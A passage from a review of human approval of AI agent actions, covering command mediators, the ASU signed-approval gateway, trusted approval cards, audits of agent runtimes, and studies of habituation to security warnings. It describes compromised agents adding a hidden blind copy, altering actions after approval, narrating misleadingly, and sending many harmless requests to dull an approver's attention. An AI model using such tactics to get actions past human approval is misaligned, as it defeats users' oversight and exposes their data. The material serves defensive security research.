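Weng tested it on two public collections that others had compiled for other purposes. One, GTFOBins, catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng expanded it into 1,330 commands. The other, tldr-pages, has 28,798 examples of normal use.

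| What the prototype did | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command pass silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted and stated a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompted and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

All 133 abuses that passed silently used a tool on the trusted list. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders and 19 wrote project files that could do harm only if a later step used them. Eight were actions harmless in themselves, such as creating a folder. The other 21 were abuses that the prototype failed to recognise.

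Among the ordinary commands, 83.4% were uninspectable only because the tool wasn't on the list. Adding tools to the list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through. Weng considers this trade-off the central finding and doubts that a mediator can escape it by examining commands alone. Better analysis helps a little. An earlier version of the mediator let 15.0% of the abuses through, and Weng cut this to 10.0%, mainly by making it detect writes outside the project folder and more attempts to read passwords and keys.

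The prototype prompted for ordinary commands more often than for abuses. It also marked ordinary commands "uninspectable" more often, so in these collections that label gives an approver no reason for suspicion. A stated danger is more useful, since it appeared over three times as often for abuses.

The results would probably be better in real work, because an obscure tool in tldr-pages counts as much as one that developers run every hour, and most developers rely on a fairly small set of tools that a trusted list could cover. Weng didn't measure how many prompts a developer would see in a working day.

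The prototype also lacks two parts of the design, interception of a live agent's actions and a trusted path, so Weng's results apply only if someone builds both. Binding does work in the prototype, which refused all three attempts to swap in a different action after approval.

### The email with the hidden copy, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues built a more complete system called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. In the email example from the start, the user wants to send a message to their manager, and the compromised agent has added a blind copy for the attacker. With ASU, the agent can't send mail by itself and has to go through a gateway, a program on a separate computer that holds the mail account's credentials.

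1. The agent sends the gateway a call to the mail tool, with the manager's address, the blind copy, the subject and the message. It may add an explanation, and here it adds the sentence that omits the blind copy.

2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same call come out the same. It puts addresses in lower case, for example, and records what type of value each field holds. Each tool has a fixed set of permitted fields, and the gateway rejects a call with any other. The blind copy is permitted, but its type is "recipient", so the gateway adds that address to the list of targets. The agent's explanation isn't part of the standard form.

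3. The gateway computes a digest of the standard form. A digest is a short value that serves as a fingerprint: changing one letter of either address would produce a different one.

4. The gateway's rules determine whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. In this case it has to ask, so it stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.

5. The gateway draws a card from the stored call and displays it on the user's phone. The title contains both addresses, and a line below it notes that there are two recipients. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box with a label warning that it may be false.

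6. If the user approves, they unlock a passkey on the phone. The phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a random number that the gateway uses only once.

7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway has checked the signature and now runs the call it stored, once. If the agent sends the details again and they have changed, their digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

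This design gives the user a chance to notice the attacker's address in step 5. The agent can't add the blind copy after the user approves, because the gateway runs only the stored call.

Users can also tick "allow similar" to avoid approving the same kind of action repeatedly. The gateway then writes a limited permission, which the phone's signature also covers. The permission can allow any amount up to a cap, or different message text, but never a different recipient.

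Kodathala and colleagues modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. The proof that nothing runs without the user's approval holds only if the user decides from the trusted part of the card, nobody else registers a passkey in the user's name, and the page showing the card is honest. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The page has to be honest because a phone's passkey, like a security key with no display, signs a value without showing what it stands for. No proof can establish whether people actually decide from the trusted part of the card.

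### What the trusted card changed

Kodathala and colleagues simulated every human approver with a program that followed fixed rules or made mistakes at an assumed rate. They also tested real language models as approvers, since some agents already send their approval requests to a model.

Fifteen models from nine vendors judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's narration and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Every model improved, since even the lowest refusal rate with the card (90%) was higher than the highest with the narration (52%). The strength of an approval as evidence, measured as it was earlier for a click by dividing the approval rate for harmless requests by the rate for unsafe ones, rose from about 1.4 to about 40.

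The low figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because in some of the tests the narration was identical for an attack and a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. The card's weakest results were for attacks that replaced a detail with something plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models refused 88% of those attacks.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none when shown the narration. In 88 of these 103 refusals, the model objected that the agent was about to send placeholder text, which the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the false-refusal rate would be about 2%. Some refusals of attacks also mentioned the placeholder, but even if all of these counted as misses, the card's catch rate would be 92%. Real users would have a similar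 problem, because a card that shows more of the action gives them more to object to, especially if it shows a message or file in a form they don't recognise.

In another experiment, Kodathala and colleagues took 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. In each, the agent described the step the user wanted while requesting the attacker's action. The researchers tested two simulated approvers. One compared everything on the screen perfectly with the user's task, which they describe as an upper limit on what a person could do. The other believed the agent's description whenever the screen showed it.

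| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded: perfect comparison | Attacks that succeeded: belief in the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 54% | 54% |
| Only the payee and the amount | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The 3% that got past perfect comparison were actions the gateway's rules allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. For the trusting approver, the card was no better than plain narration until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The language models were less trusting, and removing the explanation changed at most 2 of any model's 34 decisions. People could behave like either, and a friendly sentence is quicker to read than a list of fields. Without evidence from real users, it seems safer to leave the agent's explanation off the card, or at least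 keep it collapsed as ASU does.

Showing only the payee and the amount worked fairly well here, but less well in a test where the agent's description was honest and the simulated approver overlooked some details. In that test, 20% of the attacks got through, compared with 6% when the full card was shown. Two fields cover nearly everything that matters about a payment, but they leave out an email's extra recipient and its text.

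Other results show the card's limits. A compromised agent that sent repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver, even though ASU limits how often an agent can ask. The "allow similar" option also made careless approvers easier to exploit, because one tick approved later requests too. Attempts to redirect an approved kind of email to a new recipient succeeded 70% of the time when a careless approver had the option and 30% when they didn't.

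A trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons from a separate set of scripted attacks. But none of these attacks tampered with the computer's display, so the experiments could not test the phone's main advantage.

### Whether today's tools bind approvals

Tying the approval to the exact action worked more reliably than the card showing the action, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Attempts to use an approval for something else always succeeded when a simulated user had approved a whole session instead of an exact action, and always failed against ASU.

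Many developers don't get binding by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software kits developers use to build agents. They checked whether anyone could change an action after a person approved it and before it ran, and could measure this in eight of the runtimes.

Three passed: the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code-approval feature, and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's ADK passed in part. It resisted changes made through its normal interface, but someone who could write to its stored sessions could still substitute different details. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI failed, though the researchers rated CrewAI's gap low in severity. In five of the runtimes, someone could also use an approval twice by restoring an earlier state of the run. None of the runtimes kept a signed record that an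 outsider could verify.

A product built on one of these kits isn't necessarily vulnerable, because its developers can restrict who may resume a paused run or add their own checks. The audit also doesn't cover the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The researchers wrote manual tests for these agents but didn't run them.

An approval can be securely tied to an action and still mislead the person giving it. The researchers tried to alter signed payments in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system that lets agents make purchases, and every attempt failed. But the protocol's sample approval card showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the signature covered the merchant's identifier. Two merchants could therefore look the same to a buyer, who might mean to pay one but approve a payment to the other, which the signature would correctly record as the recipient.

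### The same approach in a web browser

*The Verifiable Action Card* describes a version for agents that operate websites. Suppose the button labelled "Save draft" actually sends 5,000 to a criminal. Before the agent presses it, trusted code ignores the label and reads the form behind the button to find the recipient, the amount and the site that will receive the data. The browser then shows a card in its own part of the window, where the page can't draw, with "Deny" as the most prominent choice. The software also looks for the recipient and the amount in the user's original instruction. Here it finds neither, so the card carries a warning.

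A web page can change after the user approves an action, so the browser checks the outgoing request as it is sent and cancels it if the recipient or amount differs from what the user approved. This check is narrower than ASU's digest, which covers every field. A page that changed only the wording of a message would apparently get past the browser's check.

The researchers tested the system with 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, in 293 trials across five language models. With no approval step, the attacks succeeded 78% of the time. An ordinary confirmation, which repeated the page's label, reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attacks succeeded. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without an approval step, and the card caused no wrongful refusals.

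The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confirmer was a program that refused every request with a warning. It shows only that, for every attack that reached a card, the software either added a warning or caught the change at the moment of sending. The same researchers also wrote both the attacks and the rules for detecting them. A busy person might approve despite a warning, and an attack that used only details from the user's own instruction might not trigger one. The invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment might get through that way, since the user had named the auditor as its recipient.

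## Keeping the approver's attention over many requests

The program that stood in for the user in that browser test would treat its thousandth warning exactly like its first, but people become less attentive over many requests. Someone who reads the first approval card of the morning carefully may approve the fortieth without taking in its contents, even if every card is genuine and accurate. They may have stopped noticing the text or decided that reading it isn't worth the time.

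### Not noticing and not bothering

Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe it as automatic. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. A close match suppresses the response, so the person looks less and relies on memory. If the warning doesn't appear for a while, the model fades and the response partly recovers. A warning that looks different also gets a stronger response because it doesn't fit the model.

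People can also ignore prompts on purpose. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and each takes ten seconds to read. Someone who reads them all spends almost three hours for each harmful request, and may still miss it despite reading carefully. If the harm would take five minutes to undo, approving requests without reading them is a sensible choice.

Decision theory gives a rule for this. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. An approver who wants to keep total costs down should refuse a request only if the details on the screen are more likely to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

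(1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval).

When half the requests are harmful, there is one harmless request for each harmful one. When one in a thousand is harmful, there are 999. A detail suspicious enough to justify refusal in an experiment may therefore not justify it at work, unless a wrong approval would do far more damage than a wrong refusal. If the employer would bear the loss, an approver can also make a decision that is right for themselves but wrong for the employer.

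Changing a prompt's appearance may regain the attention of an approver who has habituated to it. An approver who has decided that prompts aren't worth reading will probably click through the new version too, and is more likely to respond to higher stakes or fewer false alarms.

Higher stakes help, according to Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*. They showed 1,236 people on Mechanical Turk a series of dialogs, each of which controlled access to an inspirational quotation. Participants were supposed to accept quotations signed by the University of Bonn and decline those from an unknown signer. Some earned a few cents for each correct acceptance but lost their whole bonus if they accepted an unknown signer. They made the wrong choice less often than people who had no bonus, by 12 percentage points when each correct acceptance earned 2.5 cents and by 14 when it earned 10 cents.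 People who began with a run of twenty harmless dialogs made the wrong choice 16 points more often than those who began with one. Inattention therefore seems to be partly under people's control, but answering dialogs was the whole task in this study, while at work it interrupts another task.

### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

People begin to habituate to security warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging to measure people's responses to repeated warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further after that. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance with each showing.

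Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over five consecutive days. Each day the participants viewed 260 images in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 40 different warnings, each shown four times. Brain activity and the number of places their eyes rested both declined with repetition. Both partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the brain scans no longer showed significant recovery. The decline was slower for warnings that changed colour, gained a symbol, jiggled or zoomed.

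The scanner experiment differed from everyday use in both its setting and the number of warnings people saw in a quarter of an hour. The researchers therefore also ran a field trial in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three working weeks. The students had to download and rank three apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The instructions named four permissions that students should always refuse, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and students had to pass a quiz on these before starting. Students saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average.

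At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose permission screen always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose screen kept changing refused 76%.

None of the forbidden apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were false. Vance and colleagues point out that this applied equally to both groups. It could explain some or all of the 11-point fall among students with the changing screen, but it can't easily explain why the other group ended 21 points lower. That gap is the best evidence here that habituation changes what people do as well as where they look. The trial probably understates the problem in ordinary work, because more than a third of the screens contained a forbidden permission and the students knew exactly which four to look for.

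### Habits carried over from other dialogs

People can approve a screen they have never seen before out of habit, because it looks like others they have clicked through. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) describe a field experiment that tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, with different wording and appearance, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled the licence agreements that people click through when they install software, the more users agreed. Fewer agreed when the request was polite or the button text indicated that the decision was voluntary. This surprised the researchers, because studies in social psychology had found that politeness makes people more likely to comply. Their data suggested that politeness did increase consent slightly, but that most users' habitual response to the look of the dialog had a stronger effect.

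The large sample and natural setting make this strong evidence that appearance affects consent. It is weaker evidence about why, because the researchers didn't control how many licence agreements people had seen before.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, did control the earlier exposure. They recruited 600 people to sort web images of Batman into drawings and photographs under time pressure. After each image, participants had to dismiss a small notice showing their score. After either the first or the fifteenth image, a security warning appeared in place of the notice.

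One warning, a website's request for the user's location, looked much like the score notice. Acceptance rose from about 25% when it came first to about 46% when it came after fourteen score notices. For a request to install a browser extension, which looked a little less like the notice, acceptance rose from 25% to 39%, though this result was only just significant. Acceptance didn't rise for two dialogs that looked quite different, one for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet with macros. These dialogs also differed in what the user was approving, and few people accepted them at any point, so their appearance may not be the whole reason.

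The researchers also tested tiredness as a possible explanation by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck after fourteen notices took about as long to respond as people who saw it at the start. The common term "approval fatigue" is therefore a little misleading, since a rested person may be just as inattentive.

People will probably dismiss an agent's approval card without reading it if it looks like the boxes that announce updates and finished downloads. The card should look different from those boxes and appear only when there is something to decide.

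### When harmful requests are rare

Attention can fail even if nothing on the screen repeats. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a laboratory version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything give up on each picture sooner.

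The people in the experiment were searching for a known kind of object and had no other task. An approver usually has to notice an unspecified problem while trying to get something else done, and harmful requests may be much rarer than one in a hundred. The experiment can't provide a miss rate for approvals, but there is little reason to expect approvers to do better. Changing how a prompt looks doesn't make harmful requests more common, so it may not reduce the misses caused by their rarity.

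### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. An outside vendor recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing.

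Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer that Anthropic sells as part of the product refused 89% of the same commands.

Repetition within the session can't explain most of these misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought habits from other tools, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, so some of the fall could reflect which testers got that far.

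The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own projects, as the bank customers in Schechter and colleagues' study were with their own accounts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and published it when announcing that its automated reviewer would become the default. The announcement gives no examples of the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

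Figures from real use are consistent with inattention but don't prove it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most prompts are probably harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they want a better one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

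If the testers had refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users refuse prompts in general, about 3% of the time, the strength of their approval as evidence would be 97 divided by 86.4, or about 1.1. After 50 prompts it would be about 1.02, close to 1, the value at which approval provides no evidence. This is only a rough estimate because it combines data from two groups of people, but it suggests that approvals late in a session may provide very little evidence.

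A compromised agent could reduce the approver's attention by sending dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. Attackers already send people repeated sign-in prompts until someone accepts one.

### Forcing people to look

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways of drawing people's attention to the one line of a dialog that matters. They first tested these methods on people who hadn't seen them before, disguising the study as a paid review of online games, as they had in their study of fake password boxes. The installation dialog named the software's publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft".

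With an ordinary dialog, the misspelling made almost no difference. People installed the software 61% of the time when they saw the false name and 63% when they saw the true one. When they had to retype the publisher's name before installing, the rates were 32% for the false name and 60% for the true one. Bright yellow text on black had a similar effect, with rates of 39% and 65%.

Retyping the publisher's name forced people to look at it but didn't ensure that they would refuse a false one. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and went ahead, 23 later picked it out from a list of publishers. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the error and installed anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

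The researchers then tested whether the designs still worked after repetition. They asked 872 people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. For the first two and a half minutes, one line of the dialog only showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed. The line then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers measured how many people pressed "No" the first time they could.

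That experiment couldn't show how much attention people lose through repetition, because everyone had seen many dialogs before the change. The next year, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of earlier dialogs in *Harder to Ignore?*. When the dialogs had no special design, the share of people who responded to the change was a third as large after the most repetition as after the least. Busse and colleagues later repeated part of that experiment, and the table combines the results.

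| Design | Responded to the change in 2013 | Effect of more repetition in the later experiments | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 14% | Fell from 47% after one dialog to 21% after twenty (2014); from 28% to 15% (2019) | None |
| High-contrast colours | 15% | Fell (2014) | None |
| Animated highlight and a forced delay | 59% | Fell (2014) | About five seconds each time |
| Moving the pointer across the line | 58% | Held steady (2014); fell from 55% to 37% (2019) | 37 seconds at first, under five with practice |
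| Retyping the line | 73% | Held steady (2014) | The slowest, and no quicker with practice |

These tests were artificial, with dialogs that had nothing to do with security. A few participants may have seen the instruction and carried on regardless, and one said the task was fun. Designs that disabled the "Yes" button may also have tempted annoyed participants to try "No", which would make those designs look better than they are.

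### How long each remedy lasts

Colour in a prompt draws the attention of people who are new to it, but it stopped working after a few minutes of repetition, so designers shouldn't rely on it for a prompt that appears every day.

Changing the appearance works for longer. It has the best evidence over time, from a three-week field trial, and takes no extra effort from the approver. But adherence still fell, even though the researchers used 16 variations and introduced a new set of four every four days. None of these studies tested what happens after a few months, when people have seen every variation.

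Changing the approval screen's appearance may also make fakes easier to pass off, because people who are used to genuine screens changing have less reason to suspect one that looks odd. A designer could keep the trusted frame and its position constant and vary only what is inside, although these experiments don't show whether this would preserve the benefit.

**Forced delay** gives people time to read, but they can look away until the button becomes active. Its effect weakened with repetition in the 2014 experiment. The delay in those experiments came with an animated highlight, so it is unclear how much the wait contributed. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tested a timer, coloured highlighting and a social cue on website consent notices and found no significant difference in which buttons people clicked. They had 167 participants spread over several versions, so they could easily have missed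 a modest effect.

Retyping held up best, probably because a person can't do it without processing the text. Participants found it annoying, and people who have to do it forty times a day will look for a way to switch it off, so it makes more sense for a few serious requests, such as sending a file to a new address. In the email example from the start, the user would have to type the attacker's address and would find it hard not to notice it.

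Retyping is also limited because a designer has to guess which detail an attacker will alter, whereas the researchers knew which line would change and pointed people to it. Making people retype the recipient might leave them with less attention for the attachment. The designs that force people to act on the text also haven't been tested for longer than a few minutes of rapid clicking. The drop in the 2019 replication, from 55% to 37% for moving the pointer across the line, is a reason to doubt that they work indefinitely.

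**Showing fewer prompts** is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on novelty or extra effort, so its effect should last as long as the number stays low. It slows habituation and leaves time for recovery. It also reduces the low-prevalence effect, but only if the designer selectively removes prompts for harmless requests. Removing half the prompts at random would leave harmful requests just as rare among the rest.

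The evidence for showing people fewer approval requests is indirect, since none of these experiments tested whether workers who get fewer requests catch more of the harmful ones. Reducing the number still seems the best place to start, because the other remedies become harder to tolerate as prompts increase. Users also cut the number themselves if nobody does it for them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which may remove important prompts along with the rest.

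### Signs of inattention in the logs

Answer times are the easiest sign of attention to check. Busse and colleagues report that in the 2014 experiment, people typically took 10 seconds to answer a plain dialog the first time they saw it, 3.4 seconds by the third time and 1.2 seconds by the twentieth. Adults read about four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words, but the instruction that people then had to notice was ten words long.

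A designer can estimate a minimum reading time for each card from its word count and record how often people answer faster. If a card has 40 words, an answer after one second came from someone who didn't read it all. That may be harmless when a developer recognises a familiar command, but it is more worrying when the card contains something new, such as a recipient the person has never written to.

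Long answer times are much weaker evidence than short ones, because the person may have been doing something else. Forcing a delay before the approve button becomes active also hides inattention, since it removes all the fast answers. With a forced delay, the useful measure is the time between the button becoming active and the click. If most clicks come within a fraction of a second, people are probably just waiting for the button.

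Comparing response times across requests also helps. An approver who reads each card should take longer over a long or unusual one than over a short, routine one. If the times are the same for both, the content probably isn't affecting the answer.

Pointer movements are another clue to attention when people use a mouse. In the Batman experiment, Vance and colleagues found that people moved the pointer over a security warning about 37% faster after fourteen score notices than when the warning came first. Speed didn't change significantly for the duck. People differ in how fast they move a mouse, so a change in one person's speed over time is more informative than a difference between people.

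Auditors can tell from logs that an approver almost certainly didn't read a request, but not that the approver read and understood it. They also can't use logs to distinguish habituation from a deliberate decision to stop reading, since both lead to fast approvals. Asking approvers may help, because people who have decided that the prompts are useless can usually explain why, and they may be right about some of the prompts.

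## Wording the request so that it can be judged

Some approval prompts give even a careful reader no useful information, and approvers who stop reading prompts are right about those. Even if the screen is genuine, the text is accurate and the approver is paying full attention, the approver may still have no idea what pressing the button will do.

### Permissions that few people understood

Just before installing an app, Android phones used to list the permissions it requested, such as "Full Internet access" or "Read phone state and identity". The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps.

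In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, 4 looked at the permissions list, 10 didn't look but knew it existed, and 10 had never noticed it.

The survey also asked each person what three of the permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. People who said they had looked at permissions got only 30% of the questions right, compared with 19% for everyone else, so attention alone didn't help much.

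Some of the confusion came from the layout. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card, while 35% thought it let the app place calls.

People also had trouble working out what an app couldn't do. The researchers asked the 25 participants whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge, and 9 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app had no such permission, 11 thought it could send texts, including one who had written some Android software. This was mostly because they assumed another permission, such as Internet access, covered texting. To rule out texting, a user had to know that it had its own permission, one of 134 in Android at the time. An approval request can avoid this problem by stating the limits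 of an action as well as its effects, provided trusted software has checked them.

Refusals weren't always well informed either. Five of the 25 people could describe an app they had rejected because of its permissions, but one of the five couldn't explain any permission correctly and another explained only two of seven.

Felt and colleagues recommend naming risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The new wording is easier to understand, but it mentions a minor risk and leaves out a more serious one, that the app could send the user's data to someone else. The writer of a short warning has to decide which risk matters most, and a clear sentence about the wrong risk may be worse than a vague one.

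### Browser warnings in the laboratory and in use

When researchers measured what people did with real browser warnings, the results did not support the common belief that people ignore every security message. The Android results fit that belief, and earlier research on browser warnings had seemed to support it.

Before opening an encrypted connection, a browser checks the website's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the check fails, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have made a setup mistake. The browser usually can't tell which, so it displays a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

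In a 2009 laboratory study, Sunshine and colleagues showed browser warnings to 100 people who were looking up information. Akhawe and Felt report in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that 90% of them continued to their bank's website past the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% continued past the redesigned warning in Firefox 3. The rates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher for a university library's site.

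Akhawe and Felt then analysed 25.4 million real warnings, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who shared statistics with the browser makers. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

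The warnings in the first two rows appear when a site is on Google's list of dangerous sites. The list is very rarely wrong, so continuing is nearly always a mistake, and users did not continue in 77% to 93% of cases. This is strong evidence that people will heed a warning when it is rare, prominent and usually correct.

The laboratory results looked so much worse partly because some early studies tested small pop-up boxes, which browsers had replaced with full-page warnings by 2013. The laboratory setting also affected behaviour. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's experiment, 80% of people using Firefox continued past the warning to their bank's website, but over 40% of all participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task they had been given.

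Field figures are flawed too, partly because they count warnings instead of people. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome 90% for the same behaviour. This probably explains part of the gap between the two browsers in the last row of the table, though nobody measured how much.

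The browsers also couldn't record which certificate warnings were false alarms. Many of the people who continued may have been right to, so 70.2% isn't an error rate.

Some users seem to read the text. Chrome's main message named the problem with the certificate, and users continued past 82% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox's main message left out this detail, and its users' decisions varied little with the type of problem. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so a fact that should change the decision has to be in the main text.

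### A redesign that people obeyed but didn't understand

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's effort to improve Chrome's certificate warning. The team wanted people to understand the danger and, failing that, to turn back. They replaced a technical paragraph about certificates with the title "Your connection is not private" and a sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or messages. This lowered the reading level needed from eleventh grade to about sixth grade.

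To measure understanding, the researchers showed each person a warning and asked one question, collecting 7,537 answers in total. One question was whether ignoring the warning while checking email risked getting malicious software or having a hacker read the email. The correct answer was the hacker, which 49% chose after reading the new text, compared with 38% for the old. But with only two options, guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers. The old wording had apparently led people towards the wrong answer, and the new wording only removed that effect.

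No version of the warning helped people work out which information was at risk. When the warning was for a bank's website, most respondents thought a hacker could see everything on a list that included documents on their own computer.

The researchers also tested the warning on people using pre-release versions of Chrome:

| Text | Layout | Users turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
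| New | New | 58.3% |

The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". In the old layout, the clearer wording had almost no effect. Nobody saw the old text in the new layout, so the experiment can't show whether the clearer wording helped there. After the general release, the share of warnings at which users turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, which suggests that novelty wasn't the main reason for the rise.

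Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users to explain their decisions just after they responded to real warnings. The reasons varied widely with the situation, and the researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, behind the bad decisions. People may not know when habit is guiding them, so the survey could easily underestimate its influence. Still, the variety of reasons suggests that improving one sentence won't fix every misunderstanding.

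More recent work examines warnings about websites that don't use encryption. Davitt and Murdoch (2025), in *HTTPS-Only Modes*, criticise Microsoft Edge's warning, which has 16 sentences but apparently doesn't mention any danger. Its first tip is to go back to the unencrypted connection. They also analysed the views of 28 people from the community around Tor, a browser designed for anonymity, and 23 said the risk depends on what the user does on the site. Reading an article over an unencrypted connection is usually less risky than typing a password, and the browser can't determine in advance which the user will do. These opinions were collected from a small group of enthusiasts in 2022 and don't show how ordinary users respond.

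### Obeying a warning and judging a request

Akhawe and Felt describe two views of what a certificate warning is for. The first is that it should turn everybody back, even from harmless sites, so that the owners of those sites have a reason to fix their certificates. The ideal click-through rate is then zero. The second is that it should give people enough information to tell real attacks from false alarms, so that everybody stops during an attack and continues otherwise.

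A designer can measure compliance, the first aim, with one number, but measuring judgement, the second, takes both the catch rate and the false-refusal rate. Suppose a new layout raised refusals from 31% to 58% for harmful and harmless requests alike. The catch rate would nearly double, but an approval would still be no evidence that a request was harmless, because approvers would still allow both kinds equally often. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues couldn't tell how close their redesign came to this, because they didn't know which warnings were due to real attacks.

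Compliance is a reasonable aim for a browser warning, because there is a recommended answer and following it unnecessarily usually means missing only one web page. Most requests from AI agents have no recommended answer, because the software can't tell which ones should be refused. The requests are steps in work that the user asked for, and a layout that got people to refuse half of them would make the agent useless.

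An agent should ask a person for approval when the person has relevant information that the software lacks, such as what they meant by the instruction or whether they still need an old file. The request then has to include facts they can compare with what they know.

A survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* indicates which facts people use to judge a request. Of the 107 who answered its questions about permissions, 77% said they check requests more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Most were also less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task (67%) and more likely to allow one whose scope was clearly limited (81%). In interviews, practitioners also considered whether they could undo the action. The study recommends that prompts state whether an action can be reversed and how.

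These are sensible criteria, but a practitioner can apply them only if the prompt shows what the action will do. People also often decide after reading very little of the text. About 48% of the respondents said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim and 25% said they focus on the command or title. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the most important fact should probably be in the title.

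### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents usually ask for permission by showing the command they want to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

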